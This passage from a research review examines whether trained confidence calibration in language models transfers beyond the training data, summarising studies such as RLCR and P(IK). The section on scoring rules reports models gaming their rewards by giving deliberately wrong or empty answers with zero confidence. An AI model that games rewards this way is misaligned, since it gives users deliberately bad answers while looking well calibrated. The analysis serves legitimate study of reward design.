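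Yax and colleagues used five sets of questions: two from MMLU-Pro, one with four options per question and one with ten; one from MedMCQA, a large collection of medical questions; and two of generated arithmetic problems, also with four and ten options. They split each set by topic, so that the test topics never appeared in training. They held out computer science, history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin from MedMCQA. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data, because they held out easy multiplication but trained the models on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication.

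They also chose the topics so that the models were about equally accurate on training and test questions. The average gap in accuracy was less than 5 points on every set, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the results.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from stated percentages and the second from a probe. Correlation, like AUROC, also ignores the overall level of confidence, so the results show how closely the trained confidence tracks accuracy but not how low its calibration error is.

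Yax and colleagues took the correlation of trained confidence with accuracy, subtracted its correlation with output consistency, and called the difference $\Delta r$. It is positive when confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency. $\Delta r$ averaged 0.27 on the arithmetic tests and −0.12 on the medical and academic tests.

Across individual questions on the medical test, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right on questions it was very likely to answer correctly, but far too high on many that it reliably got wrong. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even though the model did worse than that on many questions. A predictor based only on consistency would behave this way, because low consistency suggests guessing, but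 no level of consistency suggests accuracy worse than guessing. On the four-option arithmetic test, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The strongest form of the local view, that nothing transfers, is false. The correlation with accuracy was 0.81, which is quite high, on ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the model had trained on none of these topics. A narrower form of the view still holds, because the model mostly transfers a measure of consistency to new topics, without the ability to recognize confident errors.

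### Testing every model on every set

If distance from the training data explains the difference, then the models trained on arithmetic should lose their advantage on other subjects. Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five test sets:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average $\Delta r$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Medical or academic questions | −0.14 |
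| Medical or academic questions | All five sets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency when the subject changed. The models trained on other subjects also tracked consistency on arithmetic, so arithmetic isn't intrinsically easy to judge.

They also computed how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a model that represents texts as vectors. The further away a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

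The order in which the models learned also fits this view. On the medical and academic sets, their confidence at first tracked consistency on both training and test questions. With more training, it came to track accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, because the models had in effect memorized which ones they got wrong, but it still tracked consistency on the test questions.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person knowledge because it uses information about the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the third-person knowledge of an observer who has watched the model answer many questions and learned where it fails.

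Yax and colleagues repeated everything with the probe in the middle of the network to test whether it had simply copied consistency from the output layer, where the answer probabilities are easy to read. Confidence still tracked consistency on the medical and academic sets ($\Delta r$ of −0.13), so copying is not the explanation. The advantage on arithmetic nearly disappeared (0.02), and so did the relationship with distance (0.07). A model's ability to predict its confident errors on familiar questions therefore seems to depend on the later layers.

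### How far these results reach

The distance explanation depends heavily on arithmetic, the only subject where confidence followed accuracy better than consistency on new questions. Arithmetic problems are closer together than medical questions, but they also differ in that a program generated them all from one template. The trend with distance appears for every training set, which supports the explanation. A firmer test would use several subjects at intermediate distances.

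Another possible explanation for the near-perfect result on arithmetic is that the add-on learned some arithmetic the original model lacked during training on 108,000 labeled problems. Qwen3.5-9B was right on only 45% of the arithmetic test, yet its trained confidence was low on problems that it reliably got wrong. Predicting such an error requires some information about the right answer or about how the model goes wrong. If the add-on did learn arithmetic, the trained network would be more like a separate, more accurate system checking the original model's answers than a model that monitors itself. Yax and colleagues can't rule this out by testing the trained networks' arithmetic, because the training left the networks unable to answer questions.

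Yax and colleagues note other limits. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Larger models may behave differently, although they still have the general problem. *BAS* (2026) reports that frontier models' stated confidence has an ECE near zero on medical exam questions, but that the models are severely overconfident on harder tasks. This result shows only that the calibration of finished models varies by task, not that calibration learned through training on confidence holds only near the training data.

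The main limit of this result is that the model was trained on exact labels for accuracy, with no human preferences. In one respect, this makes the result more discouraging for RLHF, because if a model trained on up to 100,000 direct labels learns to recognize its confident errors only on familiar questions, it is unlikely to learn more from comparisons between answers. But preference data usually cover a far wider range of topics than a set of medical questions, so more of what users ask may be close to the training data.

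### Training on trivia alone

An older experiment by Kadavath and colleagues had already found a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They tested how well a trained prediction of a model's success, called P(IK) for "I know", carried over to new tasks. One version was trained only on trivia, and another on trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on the math problems in GSM8K.

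| Test | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: all four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: all four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained version ranked arithmetic problems very well, even better than trivia, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the other version. Its ranking transferred to arithmetic, but the level of its scores did not. Neither transferred to LAMBADA, where the model gave low scores to nearly every passage. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% each time.

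Most of the errors on new tasks were underconfidence, which is unusual for a language model. Wider training also helped on GSM8K, but there it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K Brier scores are somewhat misleading because the model got most of those problems wrong. AUROC on new tasks also rose with model size, so results from small models may understate how well trained confidence transfers in large ones.

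A track record can't explain everything P(IK) does, because the score also responds sensibly to new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the figure rose to 78%, although the training questions had come without articles. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised the score, good hints more than misleading ones, and hints copied from a different problem lowered it.

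### Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

P(IK) might measure whether this particular model can answer a question, or how hard the question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a pair of models to predict their own success at trivia. Both models had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters, but Model A was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, while Model B was pretrained on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

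They then looked at test questions that only one of the two models answered correctly:

| Average predicted chance of success | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions that only it could answer, so P(IK) reflects some self-knowledge. But the difference in confidence was only about 6 points, even though the true difference on these questions was nearly as large as possible.

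In a further test, the researchers swapped the labels, training one copy of each model to predict A's success and another to predict B's. If self-knowledge matters, each model should predict its own success better than the other model does. This was true for B, with an AUROC of 0.872 when the training started from B and 0.846 when it started from A. But B, once trained on A's record, predicted A's success as well as A did (both 0.863).

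This fits the idea of third-person knowledge fairly well. It doesn't rule out first-person knowledge, because A and B shared some pretraining data and probably give inconsistent answers to many of the same questions. B might therefore judge A's performance partly from its own consistency. The swap would be more informative on subjects far from the training questions, where a private signal should still predict performance but a track record should not.

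### From one subject to another

Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence with an added output. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, instead used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence as a number. They asked the model each training question several times and measured how often its most common answer came up. The target for that question was the model's accuracy across questions it answered with that level of consistency, not whether it got that particular question right.

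These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini when it trained on one set at a time:

| Trained on | MMLU-Pro: ECE / AUROC | GSM8K: ECE / AUROC | Trivia: ECE / AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.05 / 0.68 | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.04 / 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.08 / 0.62 | 0.04 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.71 |
| Trivia | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.83 |

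ECE fell everywhere, but almost any training that lowered the model's confidence would have achieved much of that drop, because the untrained model mostly stated between 85% and 95% confidence on questions it usually got wrong. AUROC is the better test, and on each set it was highest for the model trained on that set. Training on trivia transferred worst to math, where ECE was still 0.38. Part of that error arose because the training cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%.

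Training on all three sets together carried over better. Steyvers and colleagues tested those models on three subjects that had played no part in training:

| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | Llama-3.1-70B: ECE | Llama-3.1-70B: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
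| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

Accuracy barely changed in most of these tests, so the calibration improvements in medicine and law look real. They are evidence against the view that calibration holds only near the training data, as are the gains some researchers report on unseen question sets after training with proper scoring rules.

On TruthfulQA, both models got worse. At least part of the Llama model's error must be underconfidence. It was right 82% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce an 18-point error only if it stated 100% on every question, which would make its AUROC 0.50 instead of 0.67. The models had trained on questions selected to be hard for them and were then tested on a set where they were right about 80% of the time. Like the trivia-trained P(IK), they seem to have carried over a level of confidence that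 didn't fit the new questions.

Trained calibration can also fail to transfer within a single subject. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning with a calibration reward had a 39.1% lower success rate on MinervaMath than on Math500, two sets of math problems, but stated confidence only 9.7% lower. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of confidence values the model states before reinforcement learning, rather than to distance from the training data. The model rarely tries values outside that range, so reinforcement learning has few chances to reward them. Supervised training on a wide range of confidence targets beforehand improved both calibration and discrimination under five reinforcement learning methods.

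### From one way of asking to another

Steyvers and colleagues also asked about confidence in a second way, with a comparison task in which the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. If a model has a single estimate of its chance of being right, it should use that estimate in both tasks, and training on either should help with the other.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on one way of expressing confidence mostly didn't improve the other. After training on comparisons alone, its stated confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones in the three new subjects (AUROC went from 0.67 to 0.63, from 0.71 to 0.69, and stayed at 0.58). After training on stated confidence alone, its comparisons agreed no better with its measured consistency. Some improvement did transfer, since it picked the correctly answered medical question 74% of the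 time, up from 66%.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two distinct routines. That is plausible, but we would expect the same result if the models had a single estimate all along and each kind of training improved only how they expressed it in a particular output. Training on both tasks worked best for stated confidence. Compared with training on stated confidence alone, it raised AUROC across the new subjects from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for the Llama model. It did not improve the Llama model's comparisons.

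### Tasks that need different evidence

Calibration learned on one reasoning task seems to transfer fairly well to others. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K alone, training them to state a confidence equal to the share of ten sampled solutions that were right. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 on new GSM8K problems, from 0.473 to 0.178 on harder math problems, and from 0.225 to 0.065 on science questions. Its AUROC rose from about 0.5 on each to 0.81 on GSM8K, but only to 0.63 on the harder math and 0.73 on science.

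Some of the drop in ECE on the harder math came from a rise in accuracy from 41% to 57%. The other model, Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, gained little accuracy there. Its ECE still fell from 0.379 to 0.259, but its AUROC stayed at 0.60, so its confidence fell without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, divides tasks into two families, reasoning tasks and those where the model has to retrieve or copy an answer from a text. Confidence training on one task helped with others in the same family, but made both calibration and accuracy worse on tasks in the other family.

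The paper attributes this to confidence having an incompatible meaning in each family. In a math problem, the main doubt is whether a step went wrong. When the answer is somewhere in a document, the main doubt is whether the model found the right passage. "Meaning" may be too strong a word, because 70% confidence should imply being right seven times out of ten in either case. But the model should use different evidence to arrive at that number in each case, so learning to distrust long calculations does not teach it to judge whether it has found the right passage.

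Supervised fine-tuning alone restored transfer between the families when the training separated uncertainty about reasoning from uncertainty about locating evidence. So the failure did not come from a fixed limit on what a model can learn. But this fix requires someone to identify the relevant sources of uncertainty beforehand, and a new kind of task might introduce another.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has found a similar contrast in training models to behave well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) found that training on ethical dilemmas like those in a test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on separate audits, while the effects of training on advice to users and on documents about Claude's intended character carried over more widely. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) writes that the company increasingly needs to study models'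 internal workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. This suggests that such transfer is still hard to predict, although neither source measured calibration.

### Does consistency count as global calibration?

Defenders of global calibration can accept nearly all of this but reply that the ability to track output consistency does transfer. Models trained only on arithmetic tracked their consistency on medical questions, and models tend to be right more often when they are more consistent. If a model can learn to report how consistent its answers are from training on any subject, then part of calibration is already global.

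The reply is at least partly right about ranking. It is less convincing about the level of confidence, because the same consistency can go with very different accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured GPT-4.1-mini's raw consistency before any training and found an ECE of 0.08 on trivia, where it was right 84% of the time, and 0.29 on MMLU-Pro, where it was right 54% of the time. If consistency exceeded accuracy at every level, it averaged about 92% on trivia and 83% on MMLU-Pro. Consistency was therefore only 9 points lower on MMLU-Pro, while accuracy was 30 points lower. A rule for converting consistency into confidence will fail on one of these sets if it works on the other.

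Calibration also depends on how a model got its ability. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on whether researchers had, for example, shrunk the model, damaged part of its memory or cut its reasoning short. In some conditions, models lost much of their ability but remained highly confident.

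Consistency also doesn't reveal confident errors, which users most need to be warned about. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model that reports its commitment will therefore report high confidence in a wrong answer it is committed to, such as Sydney.

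Yax and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect such errors in themselves, because a model has access only to its beliefs and not to the truth. This may be too pessimistic, since their models predicted accuracy before answering and so had no finished answer to check. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models to base their stated confidence more on the answer they had just given, and found that the improvement in calibration generalized strongly to unseen settings. Chatbots also sometimes give almost no confidence to a wrong answer when a user proposes it, even if they give it high confidence as their own answer. Models can therefore detect some confident errors, though Kim and Kang's results with answers the models had not produced suggest that they cannot detect many plausible ones.

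Relying on consistency is a problem for RLHF because preference training can change consistency itself. In the earlier illustration with two possible answers, maximizing reward raised the probability of the likelier answer from 0.70 to 0.992, while the model remained right on 70% of such questions. Its output consistency would rise from 0.12 to 0.93. A model that had learned before this training to estimate its accuracy from its consistency would become badly overconfident afterward, on familiar and unfamiliar subjects alike, even if it measured its consistency perfectly. It would need new labels to learn how its consistency now relates to its accuracy, and those labels would again come from particular subjects.

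## The view that calibration transfers when the reward pays for it

Researchers who trained models on labels of their past successes and failures found that much of the resulting calibration did not generalize far beyond the training data. A more hopeful view is that calibration will generalize if reinforcement learning rewards a model for accurate confidence in the answers it is currently giving. The model could earn that reward by learning a procedure that should work on many subjects, such as checking whether it has the evidence it needs or whether a step in its reasoning was doubtful.

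Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, suggest two further reasons why calibration might transfer. The model's accuracy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which may make what it learns more robust. The same network also produces both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on whatever the network represents about the answer.

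Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) also found early evidence of transfer in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, using its measured accuracy as the target. The model stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of arithmetic absent from training. This was the first demonstration that trained verbal confidence could carry over to a different task, though the change in task was small and the training was supervised. The later methods in this section mostly use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on correctness rather than human preferences.

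### A reward for being right and for knowing it

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reads a question, reasons in writing, gives an answer, analyzes what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. An automatic check then sets $c$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

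The first term pays for correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. (Guo, Gu and colleagues used the same reward, written differently, to train a model on factual questions.)

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

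A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p^2$, so more accurate answers still get a higher reward on average. Switching from an answer with a 70% chance of being right to one with a 30% chance would lower the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would get no reward.

The reward for correctness is essential. If the reward were only $-(q-c)^2$, an honest model would receive $-p(1-p)$ on average, and its best strategy would be to give answers that are certain to be wrong and state zero confidence. A model that Damani and colleagues trained this way learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. It had an accuracy of 0 and a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.

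*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from decisions about when to answer. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining to answer earns $2t-1$, so a model does best by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. If the model instead states a confidence $q$, it is treated as answering for every threshold up to $q$ and declining for every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is $2qc - q^2$, where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This equals the RLCR reward.

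Wu and colleagues also tried stating a threshold in each prompt and rewarding the model's decision to answer or decline. This should have taught the same skill, but the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero. So even when the right behavior would earn the most reward, training may not produce it.

### Why an unbounded log score can reward mistakes

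The squared error is not the only proper scoring rule, and log loss might seem a natural replacement because pretraining already uses it. But adding log loss to a payment of 1 for correctness can make deliberate mistakes profitable. An honest model then earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
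| 0 (a deliberate mistake) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With log loss, an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate mistake whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove when this can happen. Let $\lambda$ be the payment for correctness and $S(q,c)$ the penalty for stating $q$ when the outcome is $c$. An honest model earns $W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$. When $p$ changes slightly, the adjustment in stated confidence has no first-order effect on the reward, because honest confidence is already optimal. That leaves

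$$W'(p) = \lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0).$$

At any stated confidence $p$, a correct answer never earns less reward than a wrong one if $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ never exceeds $\lambda$. For squared error this difference is $1-2p$, which is at most 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough. For log loss it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite $\lambda$ is enough unless the stated confidence has a positive lower bound.

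Real models exploit this flaw only some of the time. Damani and colleagues replaced the squared error with log loss in their main experiment and saw no collapse, only slightly worse accuracy and calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find deliberate errors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a similar set of questions, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer them. These are its accuracies on test questions from that set:

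| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, where deliberate mistakes increase the reward most. Doubling the squared error also rewards deliberate mistakes, but only when the chance of being right is below 50%, and it did less damage. By the end of training, the model would sometimes answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

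Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe in general. When a model raises its confidence slightly from $q$, its gain if right and its loss if wrong must be in the ratio $1-q$ to $q$, so that the expected gain and loss balance exactly when its chance of being right is $q$. A right answer given with almost no confidence must also earn at least as much reward as a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

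These conditions don't fix the size of the gains and losses, which affects calibration because training never quite reaches the optimum. Some of the safe rewards penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and in most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with them ended up more overconfident than models trained with the others. Tan and colleagues tested the models on the datasets used in training, so their results show what each reward encourages but not whether calibration transfers.

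### RLCR on unseen datasets

Damani and colleagues trained their main model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions whose answers combine information from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but they removed one or both of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B directly from its pretrained version, once with RLCR and once with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness.

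They repeated the comparison with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model whose earlier training had included preference tuning. They tested all the models on HotpotQA questions that came with both relevant paragraphs and on six datasets absent from the reinforcement learning:

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unseen datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
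| with RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct before training | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| with RLVR | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| with RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 49.3% | 0.20 | 0.65 |

RLCR cut ECE on the unseen datasets by more than half compared with RLVR, with little or no loss in accuracy. AUROC also rose, so RLCR did more than lower confidence uniformly. OLMo's confidence scores even distinguished correct from incorrect answers better on the unseen datasets than on HotpotQA.

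The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR version of Qwen to analyze its uncertainty in the same way, its ECE on the unseen datasets fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR version's ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when they instructed it to skip the analysis.

They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to judge the RLVR model's answers. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC on the unseen datasets was only 0.58. This supports the idea that a model learns something more general when its reward depends on the confidence it states, although one comparison doesn't show why.

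### What the remaining error means

For both models, ECE was much higher on the unseen datasets than on HotpotQA: 0.21 against 0.03 for Qwen, and 0.20 against 0.09 for OLMo. The separate results for Qwen, in order of accuracy, show where the error comes from:

| Unseen dataset | RLVR: accuracy | ECE | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12.4% | 0.88 | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
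| Expert science (GPQA) | 39.5% | 0.60 | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 38.6% | 0.61 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 62.2% | 0.38 | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 80.1% | 0.20 | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 90.8% | 0.09 | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The RLVR model's stated confidence was close to 100% everywhere, so its ECE is the share of answers it got wrong. It looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because the questions were easy for it.

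The RLCR model's ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was in the middle of the range, and highest on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was lowest and highest. It must have been mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, because a model that is right 12% of the time has little room to be underconfident, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA for the opposite reason. If all the error on each dataset ran in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points, compared with 79 points for accuracy.

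The level of the RLCR model's confidence was hardly better suited to the six unseen datasets than a constant taken from the training task. The model was right 44% of the time on questions like those in its training, with some of the paragraphs missing. If it had stated 44% confidence in every answer on the unseen datasets, its average ECE would have been 0.24, compared with its actual 0.21.

The RLCR model's ranking of its answers did transfer to new subjects. A constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, and the model averaged 0.68. The Brier score, which reflects both level and ranking, would be 0.26 for the constant and was 0.21 for the model (lower is better). RLCR therefore taught the model something about which of its answers were more likely to be right, but the model still can't judge well how often it is right on a new subject.

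The model's confidence in competing answers shows a similar weakness. When a question has one right answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above 100% on unseen datasets. Even on the unseen datasets, the totals were closer to 100% than the RLVR model's.

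### Later methods on unseen datasets

Several groups have since tried to improve on RLCR. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state separate confidences in its answer and its reasoning. They add a penalty for any gap between the two when the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

With the extra penalty, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. When both parts of the penalty are at full weight, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 58% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. This bias toward low confidence can reduce ECE on unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident, even if the model has learned nothing about those questions.

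In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text problems in math, science and logic with a method called C3RL. The model states its confidence from 1 to 10 and gets a bonus if it is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or below. A further reward depends on how often the starting model solved the question. The bonus isn't a proper scoring rule either, because a right answer earns the same bonus at a confidence of 6 as at 10.

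CalibSFT, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, is supervised training done before reinforcement learning. It widens the range of confidence a model states by fine-tuning the model on its own responses with new confidence targets. Each target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response, and every target value has the same number of responses.

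The table compares models trained only for correctness with models trained for correctness and calibration, all on datasets absent from the reinforcement learning. Lee and Lee also ran a version of Wu and colleagues' method, which appears as behavioral calibration:

| Method and starting model | Training questions | Unseen test | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 6 datasets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
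| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 5 datasets | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Behavioral calibration, Qwen3-8B | Math | 6 datasets | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 6 datasets | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | Math | 6 datasets | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.55 → 0.69 |
| C3RL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Math, science and logic | 3 sets of image questions | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
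| CalibSFT and then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Math | 8 datasets | 0.52 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.71 |

ECE fell substantially in every row, which is good evidence that rewarding calibration helps beyond the training questions. The gains in AUROC were much less even. RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5's ECE by two-thirds, but the model's AUROC of 0.54 is close to chance. Its Brier score on the unseen datasets was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

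Part of the gain in AUROC also comes from avoiding the damage that training for correctness alone would do. Before this reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.65 on Lee and Lee's unseen datasets. RL-ARC raised it only to 0.69, while RLVR lowered it to 0.55.

Results also vary between laboratories. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA and found an average AUROC of 0.68 on unseen datasets. Lee and Lee did the same training and found 0.57, though on a different selection of unseen datasets. When the CalibSFT researchers trained Qwen3-8B on math with C3RL, its ECE on unseen datasets was 0.48, barely better than the 0.52 for RLVR. C3RL's bonus doesn't depend on which number above 5 the model states, so the low ECE in the original C3RL study may have depended on the numbers the starting model tended to state.

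CalibSFT comes closest to correcting confidence that responds too little to difficulty. Across the eight unseen datasets, the correlation between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was 0.51 after RLCR alone and 0.73 after CalibSFT and RLCR. Eight datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation rose with all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. The fine-tuning was not enough by itself, because it lowered AUROC on the unseen datasets from 0.66 to 0.61 before reinforcement learning raised it again.

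A high AUROC can also be misleading. In Yang, Yuan and colleagues' comparison, a method whose reward depended only on squared error had the highest AUROC on the image questions, 0.78, but its accuracy was 34%, down from 46% before training. A model that deliberately gives some wrong answers can easily assign them lower confidence, which raises its AUROC.

### Is a new dataset a new context?

The main objection to all these results is that the unseen datasets resemble the training data. Nearly all of them consist of single questions with short answers that a program or another model can check. Damani and colleagues also tested each RLCR model with the same instructions it had seen in training, so it always wrote its reasoning, answer, analysis and confidence in the same order. A new dataset changes the topic and difficulty, but not the conversational setting or the way the model states its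 confidence. A model could pass such a test and still be badly calibrated when a user asks for medical advice over several messages and never requests a number.

The objection is fair, although the tests were not all alike. HotpotQA supplies paragraphs to read, TriviaQA and SimpleQA rely on the model's memory, and GPQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice. The RLCR model trained on questions with missing paragraphs also ranked its answers well on trivia and math, where there were no paragraphs to go missing and it had to judge a different kind of evidence.

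A few experiments changed the format more directly. *Scaling with Confidence* made the largest change, training models on text and then testing them on questions about images. On those questions, C3RL lowered ECE from 0.41 to 0.11, and RLCR lowered it to 0.18. So calibration training on text can improve calibration on images, at least in a model that could already process both and still stated its confidence as a number from 1 to 10.

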